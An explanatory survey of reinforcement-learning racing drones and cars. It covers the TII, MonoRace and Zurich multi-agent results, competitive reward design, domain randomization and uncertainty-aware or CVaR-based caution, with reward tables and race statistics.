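Sharing the track made the drone unreliable. It crashed four times in 45 laps, and three of those crashes were collisions with Kim. He crashed twice in 63 laps and recovered from two of the three collisions. Apart from the collisions, the drone crashed only once, a slightly lower rate than Kim's, though with so few crashes the difference means little.

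Bosello and colleagues also tested the drone alone in an arena with motion capture, where it flew 27 laps without a crash. Three professional pilots crashed 14 times in 323 laps there. The researchers call this a clear reliability advantage, but a pilot with the humans' average crash rate would have about a 30% chance of flying 27 laps without crashing.

### MonoRace and its choice of policies

A drone trained with reinforcement learning beat human pilots again in April 2025, when Delft University of Technology's entry won a knockout tournament against them at the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL). DeGeurin (2026) notes in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* that this was the first time an AI-controlled drone had beaten a human in an international racing competition, because Swift's races took place in a laboratory setting.

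The drone in *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) had one camera and an inertial sensor, and its designers had no motion capture at any stage. Its policy, also trained with PPO, was even narrower than Swift's, with three layers of 64 neurons. The policy commanded the motors directly, 500 times a second, and the drone reached 28.23 metres per second (about 102 km/h).

The team took six policies to the competition, each named after its fastest time for the two-lap course. M16 had finished in about 16 seconds and M23 in about 23. The slower policies were more reliable. All six had the same crash penalty of 10 points, so the difference in caution came from elsewhere in the training.

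One source was a cap on rewarded speed. The two slowest policies earned nothing extra for progress towards a gate faster than 10 metres per second, which removed much of the incentive to fly faster. Another was the size of the simulated gates. The real gates had openings 1.5 metres wide, but M23 trained with openings of 0.40 metres, and M16 mostly with 0.55. The simulator treated the drone as a point, so M23 had to cross within 20 centimetres of the centre line to avoid a simulated crash. On a real gate, the same path would leave at least 55 centimetres between the middle of the drone and the frame. The designers created this safety margin by making the simulated gates too small, and the policy could not trade it for speed.

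An early policy switched the motors almost constantly between minimum and maximum power. The motors overheated, which hurt the drone's chances in a way the reward did not account for. Swift's developers added another penalty, for large, sudden changes in motor commands, which reduced the problem.

| Racer | Attempts | Crashes or failures |
|---|---|---|
| MonoRace M23, the most reliable policy | 43 flights | 5 unsuccessful flights |
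| MonoRace M17, winner of the solo time trial | 7 flights | 2 crashes |
| TII drone in the hangar | 45 laps | 4 crashes, 3 of them with Kim |
| Minchan Kim in the hangar | 63 laps | 2 crashes |

The rows are only loosely comparable, because a full MonoRace flight covered two laps of a longer course, and most of M23's failures came from development or hardware problems. Both of M17's crashes happened when hard manoeuvres pushed the accelerometer beyond its 16 g range. This corrupted the position estimate, so the policy flew accurately towards the wrong place. After the team began replacing the faulty readings with calculated accelerations, M17 completed its remaining three flights. These three successes are encouraging but compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.

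Simulation predicted completion times well but gave little warning of such failures. Every policy succeeded in roughly 90% of simulated flights. The simulation did not model the errors in vision-based position estimates that caused some of the real crashes.

### The fastest policy against human pilots

MonoRace could not adjust its pace to its opponent, but its designers could change policies between races. They used M17 in the quarter-final and M16, their fastest, in the semi-final and final. The official results list no finishing times for the three humans it beat, or for MonoRace in the final.

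By the reasoning in the last-lap example, M16 was probably a riskier choice than the team needed. Its opponent in the final, a pilot called Yuki, had a best recorded time of 20.74 seconds in the tournament before that race, and M16 had just flown 16.59. M18's best time of under 19 seconds would still have left a comfortable lead, although Yuki might have flown faster under pressure. The team won with M16, but they had entered the policy with the best lap time rather than the one most likely to finish ahead.

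In a separate race between four AI drones, MonoRace started first and flew so fast that it had to lap the others. It could not detect them and flew into one, finishing third. Collisions with an opponent also caused four of Swift's ten losses.

### Competitions in 2026

Kim raced TII's drone again in January 2026, in a best-of-nine final at A2RL's second season, and won 5–4. According to Bernama, the drone was the fastest AI entrant, with a lap of 12.032 seconds against 12.832 for the Delft team.

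He exploited the drone's inflexibility. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that in the early heats he often let the drone take the lead, flew cleanly behind it and benefited when it crashed. The last-lap example assumed an opponent that never crashes, but a racer who is behind one that often crashes may do better to wait than to attack.

In the deciding heat Kim pushed harder from the start, and the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. Dajani says the drone was ahead of Kim during that heat, while DroneLife (2026) says Kim was still leading when it hit the gate. If the drone was ahead, flying at full speed may have been an unnecessary risk, but if it was behind in the last heat, taking more risk made sense. Dajani does not say whether TII still used a model predictive controller, so the result may not be evidence about reinforcement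 learning.

Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the TII team, attributed the defeat to a difference in recovery. Kim had also fallen during the contest but was able to fly on. She added that changes in lighting and disturbed air from a nearby drone could disrupt the AI's sensors.

Another 2026 competition, the AI Grand Prix, penalized crashes differently. Each team received four identical drones and was out if it wrecked them all. Brejlová, in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, describes the semi-final in California. Ten of the 15 teams would advance, so a slow, safe flight could be the best strategy. One team's drone flew into the first gate at full speed and broke apart. A Czech team, Remānguys, had its drone search slowly for one gate at a time, which its chief executive compared to a robot vacuum cleaner crossing a flat. The team came ninth and qualified for the final in Ohio, scheduled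 for mid-November.

### Closed arenas

At top speed, the 966-gram MonoRace drone has about 385 joules of kinetic energy, as much as a 10-kilogram weight that has fallen nearly four metres. Neither its reward nor Swift's includes any term for people. In simulation, Swift was penalised for leaving the permitted flight space. This only trained the policy to stay inside and could not stop a real drone whose position estimate had failed.

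The physical surroundings have to provide that protection. The 2025 A2RL race took place in a hall measuring 100 by 30 metres, and the AI Grand Prix also holds its races indoors. With walls, or nets between the course and the spectators, a crash usually results in a broken drone and a lost race, so a racing team can reasonably accept crash rates that would be intolerable over a street.

Bahnam and colleagues expect that slight changes to the reward would let similar drones fly quickly on ordinary missions and slow down when safety requires it. They have not tested this, and MonoRace could not even detect another drone on the same track.

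## Races between several drones: caution learned from opponents

Swift lost four of its 25 races by colliding with an opponent it could not detect. The University of Zurich laboratory that built it, working with Google DeepMind, has since trained drones that receive every rival's position. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ismail Geles and colleagues raced up to four drones at once on Swift's 75-metre track, at about 22 metres per second. They concluded that the drones had learned from racing against varied opponents to avoid one another.

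### Five training methods

The researchers compared five training methods, all based on PPO. A single-agent policy practised alone and, like Swift, received no information about rivals. In "independent PPO", four policies learned at the same time in shared races. In self-play, one policy learned against saved earlier versions of itself. League training, which DeepMind developed for AlphaStar, added outside opponents to those earlier versions.

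The fifth method was league training with the rivals' positions given to the network in a cruder form, as a list with zeros in the empty places. The normal version used an attention encoder, a part of the network that condenses information about any number of rivals, in any order, into a summary of fixed size.

A league-trained policy faced its own past versions 75% of the time. The training program saved about 55 of these and favoured recent ones, so by the end the newest was about 37 times as likely to appear as the oldest. The other 25% of the time, opponents came from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Sixteen were independent-PPO policies from various stages of training, which flew different lines around the course. The other four were single-agent policies, which fly as fast as they can and never give way. If every policy in the fixed pool was equally likely to appear, the single-agent policies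 made up only 5% of all opponents.

Training focused on speed first. At first, the learner could not see its rivals and could fly through them, and the gates were twice their real size. The rivals became visible and solid later. Knox and colleagues suggest a similar order for road driving.

The simulator also modelled downwash, the air a drone's propellers push down, which disturbs any drone flying through it. At every step, 96 particles left each rotor in a widening cone and then slowed down. Their starting speed was √(T / 2ρA), where T is the thrust, ρ the density of air and A the area the propellers sweep. For these 220-gram drones, that is about 7 metres per second when hovering and about 18 at full thrust.

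To test whether training with downwash mattered, Geles and colleagues had two drones fly in circles, one 0.5 metres above the other, with a reward for holding a steady 2.5 metres per second. A lower drone trained without downwash could not keep a consistent height when it followed the upper one, while one trained with downwash kept its height and sped up to get ahead of the disturbed air. Learning about a hazard therefore doesn't always make a policy slower.

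### What a collision cost

The policy acted 50 times a second. The last column of the table gives the size of each part of the reward at 15 metres per second, roughly the average speed over a five-second lap. These values are correct only if no scale factors apply beyond the published ones.

| Reward term | Rule | Value at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 1 point per metre gained towards the next gate | +0.30 per step |
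| Race position | 0.01 for first of four, falling to 0.0025 for last | +0.0025 to +0.01 per step |
| Rotation | 0.005 × rotation rate | −0.05 per step at 10 radians per second |
| Closeness to a rival | (1 + 0.01 × speed) × e^(−7x) | −0.035 per step at 15 cm |
| Hitting another drone | 1 + 0.01 × speed | −1.15, once |
| Hitting a wall | 1 + speed | −16, once |
| Hitting a gate | 1 + an amount that grows with the square of the drone's error at the gate | Depends on the error |

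In the closeness term, x is 0 at a distance of 10 centimetres, the simulator's collision radius, and 1 at 20 centimetres, beyond which there is no penalty. A drone closing on another at 5 metres per second covers those 10 centimetres in a single step. The term therefore discourages drones from hovering almost in contact, but a drone approaching fast gets little warning.

A collision normally ended the episode, and the drone's largest loss was the reward it would have earned afterwards, which the table does not include. With the discount factor of 0.985 per step, a reward one second away keeps 47% of its value, and steady progress of 0.30 points a step is worth 0.30 / (1 − 0.985), or 20 points, before deductions for rotation. The explicit penalty for hitting another drone is only about 1 point, so lost progress made up roughly 95% of the total loss from a mid-air crash.

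One in ten collisions between drones, chosen at random, did not end the episode, because real drones sometimes survive collisions. This also gave the policy some practice at continuing to fly after contact, which Swift never had.

### 64,000 simulated races

For the main test, the researchers took four policies from each method, drew 1,000 line-ups of four drones from this pool of 20, and raced each line-up 64 times. The middle column below gives average lap times from these mixed races. The last column comes from a second test, in which each policy raced against copies of itself.

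| Training method | Average lap, mixed races | Result when four identical copies race |
|---|---|---|
| Single-agent | 4.93 s | 85% chance of a collision at the first gate |
| Independent PPO | 5.02 s | About 60% of the race completed |
| Self-play | 5.06 s | About 90% completed |
| League | 4.96 s | About 90% completed |

In the mixed races, single-agent policies were the fastest but crashed the most, and they failed to finish more often than not. League-trained policies completed more of the race than any others and rarely came last. The single-agent policies still took the most first places, and Geles and colleagues acknowledge that they might be the better choice if only winning counts. The league policies were 0.03 seconds a lap slower and won less often but were much more likely to finish, which is restraint in the sense used here.

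The mixed races probably favoured the league policies a little, because they had already trained against two of the kinds of opponent in those races, single-agent and independent-PPO policies, whereas the self-play policies had trained against neither.

The second test used one to eight identical drones. Averaged over these group sizes, single-agent policies crashed 77.99% of the time and league-trained policies 23.30%, a reduction of 70%. The single-agent figure is close to a worst case, because identical drones that cannot detect one another all take the same line to the first gate.

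Policies trained together with independent PPO almost never collided, because each had settled on its own line around the course. When copies of a single policy raced each other, this arrangement no longer worked, and they completed only about 60% of the race. Each policy had learned to avoid its three training partners but not other drones in general.

League policies performed better than self-play policies in crowded races, but they too had trained with at most four drones on the track. With eight drones, they completed only 56% of the race on average.

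### Nine races against a champion

The human opponent was Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion who had also raced Swift. He flew a drone identical to the policy's. In the table, completion is the share of a race's 21 gate passages that a drone made before a collision ended its race.

| Type of race | Number of races | League policy's completion | Schaepper's completion |
|---|---|---|---|
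| Solo time trials | 13 for the policy, 10 for Schaepper | 100% | 100% |
| Two AI drones | 3 | 100% | – |
| Three AI drones | 3 | 100% | – |
| Four AI drones | 3 | 90.87% | – |
| One AI drone against Schaepper | 5 | 100% | 53.33% |
| Three AI drones against Schaepper | 4 | 91.67% | 58.33% |

An AI drone finished ahead of Schaepper in every race. He beat any of them only once, when two collided and he came second.

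Average completion makes the four-drone results look better than a count of finishers would, because a drone that crashes halfway still counts as 50% complete. In the all-AI races, the 12 entries missed a total of 23 gates, which is more than one drone can miss, so at least two crashed. Two more were eliminated in the collision that gave Schaepper second place. So at least four of the 24 AI entries in four-drone races, or one in six, failed to finish.

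The one-against-one results are also less certain than the percentages suggest. The policy finished all five of its races, which is compatible with a true finishing rate as low as 55%. Schaepper's figures imply that he failed to finish three or four of his five. Between equally reliable racers, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six if he failed to finish three, and about one time in 21 if he failed to finish four. In one of the races the policy finished, its drone made contact with Schaepper's in mid-air and evidently survived.

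Geles and colleagues attribute Schaepper's crashes to competitive pressure. He was usually behind, and he tried increasingly aggressive manoeuvres to catch up, often hitting a gate or losing control. He also says that falling behind at the start forces a pilot to take riskier lines. As in the last-lap example, taking those risks may have been the right decision for someone who wanted to win.

Schaepper nearly always fell behind at the start. With a flying start, his best lap was 5.19 seconds, close to the policy's 5.10. From a standing start in the time trials, his best first lap was 6.627 seconds, compared with 5.540 for the policy. Part of this gap may be because the AI drones started from a hover, while Schaepper chose to start from a podium.

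Because he started poorly, the policy seldom had to follow a human closely or compete with one for a gate. As the researchers point out about earlier duels, a leader has little chance of hitting the only other drone on the course. The absence of human–AI collisions in the four-drone races is therefore weak evidence that the policy would fly safely close to people's drones.

The policy also had far better information. A system of 42 cameras around the hall measured every drone's position and velocity up to 400 times a second, while Schaepper had only the view from his own drone's camera. He said that tight groups of drones were hard to anticipate and overtake, and that human pilots would struggle to fly so close together. Flying this close may be safe for a policy with nearly exact measurements, but it is hardly conservative. The researchers did add measurement noise in training and sometimes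 hid opponents from the policy. They expect racing with onboard cameras to be harder, because a limited field of view would leave some rivals out of sight.

One human pilot is too few to support the general claim that people take more risks under pressure while learned policies do not. The policy's steady safety margins may also simply reflect a reward that depended little on its place in the race. Moving from last to first of four added 0.0075 points a step, about 2.5% of what the policy earned from progress.

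### Opponents or penalties?

The University of Zurich Robotics & Perception Group concludes on its project page that the way to robots that can share space lies in the demands of interacting with others, "not in isolated safety constraints". The paper similarly suggests that self-play could lead to systems that are "safe by design rather than by restriction".

This is accurate in that no safety layer corrected the policy's commands and only the motors' physical maximum limited thrust. But the designers discouraged collisions by penalizing impact and closeness and by ending all further reward after a collision. In the first stage of training, the learner could fly through its rivals, so a policy trained only at that stage would have no reason to avoid them.

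Geles and colleagues varied one coefficient, normally 0.01, that sets how strongly speed increases the penalties for being close to another drone and for hitting one. They trained league policies with values of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and raced four copies of each. They found that lower values made the drones faster and riskier, but average lap times stayed between 4.95 and 4.99 seconds, and completion rates between 80% and 95%. The effect was modest even though the highest value raised the penalty for hitting another drone at 15 metres per second from about 1 point to 16.

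This supports the idea that lost progress, rather than the explicit penalty, was the main deterrent. It does not show that the policies would be careful without penalties, because even with the coefficient at 0, a collision subtracted 1 point and ended the episode, and closeness subtracted up to 1 point a step. None of the experiments removed all the collision terms. Wurman and colleagues did so with Gran Turismo Sophy, and its policies became much too aggressive.

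The best evidence that varied opponents help comes from comparing training methods whose policies could all see their rivals. In races between four identical copies, completion was about 60% for policies trained with three fixed partners and about 90% for policies trained against a long series of earlier versions of themselves. Adding the 20 outside policies made no clear difference with four drones, but it improved completion in larger fields and in the mixed races, and it cut the average lap from 5.06 seconds to 4.96. The difference between 77.99% and 23.30% is much weaker evidence about variety, because the single-agent policies also could not see their rivals.

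Training against varied opponents can make a policy too cautious. In Gran Turismo, policies that trained against accident-prone drivers became timid and kept their distance. The Zurich league, where perhaps one opponent in 20 was reckless, produced a faster and safer policy than self-play did. The proportion of reckless opponents may explain the difference, but Geles and colleagues did not vary it.

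Opponents could help only if the network could use information about them. The league policies without the attention encoder faced the same opponents and penalties, yet they performed worse than the single-agent policies and hit gates more often than they hit other drones.

The researchers also used PPO's critic network to estimate the value of different positions during a real overtaking manoeuvre. The estimates were low close to a rival and in the space the rival was about to enter. The critic had therefore learned to anticipate collisions, but only as a reduction in the reward it predicts.

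### A reward for beating the opponent

In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (December 2025), Vineet Pasumarti, Lorenzo Bianchi and Antonio Loquercio relied more heavily on competition. Their two drones learned by racing each other, without the progress reward used to train Swift and the later Zurich drones. They describe the objective as winning the race, though the reward was slightly broader. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind and 50 for completing a lap first. It lost 2 points for a crash, 0.1 for contact and a small amount for rapid rotation.

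On the six-gate track, leading for a whole lap earned 110 points and following for a whole lap earned 30. This difference of up to 80 points a lap gave the drones a strong reason to respond to their opponent, and they learned to overtake and block. In one real race, the leading drone swung wide as it entered a gate and pushed its rival into the frame. The reward did not discourage this, because it penalized a drone only for its own crashes and contacts.

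The same policy flew more slowly after its opponent had crashed. Its top speed was 8.7 metres per second, compared with 9.9 when the opponent was still racing, and its speed through the final gate was 5.4, compared with 8.3. The authors call this risk-averse, but a policy that only maximizes expected return would also slow down. Once nobody can overtake it, flying faster earns the same points only slightly sooner, while a crash still forfeits them.

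In simulation, the competitive policy won 91.17% of its races on average against policies from three other training methods. Two of those methods trained a drone alone, one with a progress reward and the other with the same gate and lap rewards as the competitive policy. The paper gives detailed collision counts only for these solo policies, with each count taken from 50 runs of three laps.

| Track | Progress reward: collisions | Progress reward: success rate | Gate and lap rewards: collisions | Gate and lap rewards: success rate |
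|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Figure of eight with obstacles | 175 | 0% | 12 | 98% |
| Complex | 1 | 98% | 16 | 94% |
| Complex with obstacles | 0 | 0% | 69 | 0% |

The progress-trained policy never completed a run on the complex track with obstacles. Like the parked car, it had no collisions because it did not do its task. The obstacles forced a drone to move away from the next gate before reaching it, and the progress reward penalized that movement.

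In real races, Pasumarti and colleagues report substantially fewer collisions and crashes per lap for the competitive policy than for the policy trained solo with a progress reward, although neither policy collided in the matching simulations. The competitive policy's average speed also differed less from simulation, by 0.43 metres per second compared with 0.76 for the solo policy. They suspect that an opponent's interference works like domain randomization, exposing the policy to more varied situations, but they have not tested this. The sample is small, with three races of three laps on each track layout.

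The competitive policy was less reliable against an unfamiliar rival. The third of the other methods combined a progress reward with an overtaking bonus, and its policy flew erratically on real drones. That policy consistently lost to the other opponents, but all three of its races against the competitive policy ended in draws because both drones crashed. In two of them, the competitive policy crashed while it had a clear lead. The competitive policy had trained with a single partner. In Zurich, training with a few fixed partners had also produced policies that avoided collisions with those partners but not with others.

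## When uncertainty about physics makes a policy slow down

Most of the racing drones described so far learned to fly in a simulator, and no simulator matches a real machine exactly. Batteries weaken, propellers wear and dust makes a track slippery. Engineers usually prepare a policy for such differences with domain randomization, which varies the simulated physics from one training episode to the next. A policy trained this way often moves more slowly and leaves more room for error, even though its reward has not changed.

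### Training for the average of many simulators

Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, write domain randomization as an optimization problem. Let m stand for one setting of the physics, such as a particular mass and friction, and J(π, m) for the expected return of policy π under that setting. Training looks for the policy with the highest value of

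E[ J(π, m) ], with m drawn from p,

where E means the average and p is the distribution of settings that the designers have chosen. The result is the best policy on average across p. It need not be the best for any single machine, including the real one.

The choice of p therefore matters a lot. Vuong and colleagues trained walking and hopping robots in one simulator and tested them in another. When a search program chose p, the robots scored on average 80% and 102% higher than with default ranges. Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2019) warn in *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* that too narrow a range produces policies that fail on unfamiliar physics, while too wide a range can produce policies that perform poorly everywhere.

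### An illustration: a bend with unknown grip

An invented example shows why hidden physics can slow a policy down. A car takes a bend with a radius of 10 metres. If the friction coefficient is μ, the car skids at any speed above

v = √(μ × 9.81 × 10) metres per second.

The car's score is its speed in metres per second, minus a penalty if it skids. Its top speed is 11.3 m/s. If the friction is always 1.0, the best speed is 9.9 m/s and the car never skids.

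Suppose friction varies between 0.7 and 1.3 from one attempt to the next, with every value equally likely, and the policy cannot observe it. The average is still 1.0, but at 9.9 metres per second the car skids half the time. At a speed v between 8.3 and 11.3 metres per second, the chance of a skid is (v²/98.1 − 0.7) / 0.6. The best speed depends on the penalty.

| Penalty for a skid | Best speed, friction known to be 1.0 | Best speed, friction hidden | Chance of a skid, friction hidden |
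|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.9 m/s | 10.5 m/s | 71% |
| 3.0 | 9.9 m/s | 9.8 m/s | 47% |
| 3.2 | 9.9 m/s | 9.2 m/s | 27% |
| 3.6 or more | 9.9 m/s | 8.3 m/s | 0% |

With a large enough penalty, the policy that cannot measure the friction always drives at 8.3 metres per second, which is safe even at the lowest friction. Over the same range of friction, a policy that can measure it drives at the highest safe speed each time, between 8.3 and 11.3 metres per second, and averages about 9.9 without ever skidding.

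This kind of caution decreases as engineers learn more about the physics. If they measured the track and narrowed the range to 0.85–1.15, the safe speed would rise from 8.3 to 9.1. For tasks that need speed or precision, Lee recommends measuring the important physics first, then randomizing only what remains uncertain. Otherwise the policy may be too conservative even on a robot that matches the designers' best estimate.

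A policy can also estimate the physics for itself. Mozifian and colleagues describe policies that receive the friction or mass as an extra input during training and an estimate of it afterwards. Some methods calculate that estimate from the robot's recent movements. Lee cautions that remembering past measurements helps only if those measurements contain information about the hidden quantity. For example, a policy that never drives a car near its limit of grip may get little information about where that limit is.

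### Averages, worst cases and the worst share

Training a policy to maximise its average score gives rare conditions little weight. Suppose the friction on the bend is 1.0 on 99 days out of 100 and 0.5 on the other, when there is ice the car cannot detect. The car has to choose between 9.9 metres per second and 7.0, the limit on ice. Driving at the slower speed scores 2.9 points less every day and prevents a skid on one day in 100, so it has the better average only if the penalty for a skid is more than 290 points.

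Worst-case training instead maximizes the return under the least favourable physics:

max over π of ( min over m of J(π, m) ).

The policy would choose the slower speed if the penalty for a skid exceeded 2.9 points, however rare the ice. The weakness is that a single far-fetched setting can make the policy slow down everywhere.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise. It is the average over the worst share of outcomes, and the designer chooses the share, α. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, write it as

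CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α Z(u) du,

where Z(u) is the return at quantile u, so that Z(0.1) is the level that the worst 10% of outcomes do not exceed. With α = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. On the icy bend with α = 0.1, the icy day makes up a tenth of the outcomes that count, so the slower speed wins once a skid costs more than 29 points. In an early application that Mozifian and colleagues describe, Rajeswaran and colleagues concentrated training on the small share of simulated settings in which the policy did worst.

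### The cost in speed for small cars and drones

*On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski et al., 2025) tested randomization on a 1:8-scale electric car that raced alone around a 17-metre track. Motion-capture cameras supplied its position. The policy earned reward for progress along the centre line and lost 1 point for leaving the track. In training, the simulated friction varied around its measured value with a standard deviation of 0, 2, 5 or 10%.

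More variation in friction generally led to slower laps and less driving outside the track. The researchers explain that their policy had no memory from which to infer the friction, so, like the car on the bend, it had to drive in a way that suited every value. When they varied all the car's parameters, including its mass and weight distribution, however, the policies were slower than with friction alone and also strayed farther off the track.

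The researchers settled on 2% variation in friction alone for their final policy. That policy averaged 5.77 seconds a lap, compared with 5.80 for a model predictive controller and 5.94 for a driver who had come fifth in the Polish indoor championship for radio-controlled cars. They also measured how far and for how long each car was off the track. By this measure, the policy's error was 2.6 times the predictive controller's and about a ninth of the human's. The human may have been at a disadvantage because the surface was more slippery than a normal competition track.

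*One Net to Rule Them All* (Ferede, Blaha and colleagues, Delft University of Technology, 2025) compared levels of randomization on two racing drones, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch. The researchers trained policies for each drone with 0, 10, 20 and 30% variation in its physical parameters. They also trained one general policy on ranges wide enough to include both drones. The table gives the results for the 5-inch drone. Each policy made three real flights of 12 seconds.

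| Variation in training | Crash rate in simulation | Average speed in simulation | Average speed in real flight | Gates passed in real flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 11.3 m/s | Failed | 8 to 13 |
| 10% | 1.5% | 10.5 m/s | 8.7 m/s | 46 to 47 |
| 20% | 0.3% | 10.0 m/s | 8.1 m/s | 48 to 49 |
| 30% | 0.1% | 8.0 m/s | 7.0 m/s | 41 to 42 |
| General policy | 1.2% | 9.1 m/s | 7.8 m/s | 46 |

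The policy trained on a single set of physics was the fastest in the simulator but did not work on the real drone. Among the policies that did work, those trained with more varied physics flew more slowly. The 20% policy still passed slightly more gates than the 10% policy, so it must have taken a shorter route.

The general policy is an exception to this pattern. It trained on far wider ranges than the 30% policy, yet it flew the 5-inch drone faster. One possible reason is that its simulated drones were more plausible. They varied widely in how strongly their motors rolled them, but the four motors on each drone were similar. For the 30% policy, the simulator varied each motor separately, so the motors on a single drone could differ greatly in this strength. Lee warns against randomizing implausible combinations of this kind.

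A second result is harder to reconcile with the bend example, which implies that a policy should do better with information about the physics. Ferede and colleagues gave policies their recent actions, their recent states or the simulator's true parameters as extra inputs, and none of these clearly improved the return. They call this unexpected and suggest that longer training or different settings might change it.

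### Margins at the gates

The reward can also produce a wide safety margin. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023), from Swift's laboratory, compared a policy trained with PPO to two optimal control methods, which compute commands from a mathematical model of the drone. Trajectory tracking follows the fastest possible flight, calculated in advance, and is designed to reach each point at the planned time. Contouring control also follows a planned path but adjusts its timing during the flight.

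All three methods relied on the same simple model of the drone. The researchers tested them in a simulator with that model, in a simulator with realistic aerodynamics, and on a real drone.

| Setting | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% success | 5.14 s, 100% success |
| Realistic simulator | 0% success | 5.34 s, 20% success | 5.26 s, 100% success |
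| Real drone | 0% success | 5.54 s, 50% success | 5.35 s, 85% success |

The fastest possible flight uses all of the motors' power, which leaves little for correcting errors. Earlier researchers had made trajectory tracking succeed on every real flight, but only by planning with less thrust than the motors could deliver, and a lap then took 6.12 seconds. The learned policy needed no imposed limit. Its laps were 0.22 seconds slower under the simple model, but it was much more reliable in all three settings.

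To find out why, Song and colleagues trained two more policies, both without randomization. One, rewarded for following the precomputed trajectory, flew closer to the gate edges and failed in the realistic simulator. The other, rewarded for progress towards the centre of the next gate, left wider margins and passed every gate. Since it trained without randomized physics, its margins likely came from the reward, which draws the drone towards the middle of each gate whether or not the physics is uncertain.

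Such a margin may be larger than the danger requires. For the Delft track, Ferede and colleagues calculated an ideal lap of 1.07 seconds for the 5-inch drone, or 1.53 seconds if it had to cross every gate at its centre. Their fastest policies took 1.6 seconds in simulation and 1.9 in reality. They conclude that the reward needs terms to tune the balance between risk and speed, so that a drone can fly closer to the gates' edges.

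Accurate sensing makes smaller margins possible. In June 2022, Song and colleagues flew a more powerful drone in time trials against the three champions who also raced Swift. Their policy beat all three and passed closer to the gate edges than they did. The researchers attribute this partly to the motion-capture system, which gave the policy the drone's almost exact position.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested Swift in simulation, combining simple or realistic aerodynamics with exact or noisy position estimates. A comparison policy that relied on randomization alone finished the course only with simple aerodynamics and exact estimates. Swift's policy succeeded in all four combinations, with slightly slower laps in the harder ones.

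The comparison favoured Swift, because only its policy had learned from real data. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore gave the other methods the same model of position errors and retested them with simple aerodynamics. These methods then completed more of the course, but still could not finish it reliably. Since Song and colleagues' randomized policy did cope with realistic aerodynamics, success probably depends on how closely the randomized errors resemble the real ones.

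### Slowing down near the unfamiliar

Randomization determines a policy's caution before the policy leaves the simulator. A robot can instead estimate, as it moves, how reliable its own predictions are. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) developed such a method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* for robots that learn from real collisions and must survive them.

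Their neural network receives a camera image and a planned series of movements, and it outputs a number f. The function L(f) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)) converts this number to a probability of collision. The researchers trained several copies of the network, each on a different random sample of the data. They also switched off a few of the network's units at random for each prediction, a technique called dropout. The resulting predictions tend to agree in familiar surroundings and differ in unfamiliar ones. The robot uses this spread to make a pessimistic estimate of the collision risk,

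P = L( mean of f + λ × standard deviation of f ),

and chooses the movements with the lowest value of

task cost + P × c × speed².

The designers set λ and c. If f has a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 2, for example, the ordinary estimate of the collision risk is about 5%, while the pessimistic estimate with λ = 1 is 27%. Because the penalty for a collision rises with the square of speed, the robot can reduce the penalty by slowing down. In a familiar open space, P is close to zero and the robot can move at full speed.

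In simulation, a drone that used this method crashed at lower speeds while learning, although a very high λ made it worse at its task. To check that the uncertainty estimate mattered, Kahn and colleagues replaced the standard deviation with a constant. Small and medium constants did not make training safer. A large one made it safer, but the drone then performed much worse. Raising c did not make training safer either, so the benefit came from slowing down where uncertainty was high.

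On a real drone, the method substantially reduced collisions, especially fast ones, but the drone did not reach its target speed. A small car using the method had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second and drove about as well as one without it. The car result comes from only two training runs per setting.

Researchers still use these techniques. *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026) combines three networks with 20 random dropout patterns each to predict where a robot's feet will land and how uncertain the prediction is. *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026) uses uncertainty to balance risk against speed in fast off-road driving. The paper compares the result to a human driver, who drives fast in open areas and slowly in tight ones.

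Kahn and colleagues warn that the method depends on accurate estimates of uncertainty. If the estimates are too low, the robot may crash at speed, and if they are too high, it stays slow permanently. There is some encouraging evidence from simulated traffic, where *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that the most uncertain agents collided, left the road or failed to finish 14.8 times as often as the least uncertain.

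Marvi and colleagues used uncertainty to make training harder. They rewarded half of their agents for making nearby agents uncertain, while the other half learned to drive safely in the situations this created. This training raised the score on a benchmark from the nuPlan driving dataset to 99.12%, from 97.97% with ordinary self-play. This practice removes some of the uncertainty that would otherwise be a reason for caution.

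### An adjustable level of risk

Disagreement between networks reflects gaps in what they have learned. Some risk would remain even with perfect knowledge, because gusts of wind and other people's actions are partly random. Distributional reinforcement learning accounts for this risk by training the critic to predict the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only the average. The controller can then rank actions by their CVaR, and designers can change α without retraining the critic. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses several such critics. Disagreement between them measures gaps in learning, and the spread of returns each one predicts measures randomness.

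Choosing α is difficult. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, point out that a risk-neutral walking policy may fail on rough ground, while a risk-averse one is too slow on flat ground. They trained a set of policies, each with a different α, to maximize average return while keeping CVaR above a minimum that rose during training. Under disturbances, their method achieved nearly twice the return of an ordinary PPO policy, both on average and in the worst outcomes.

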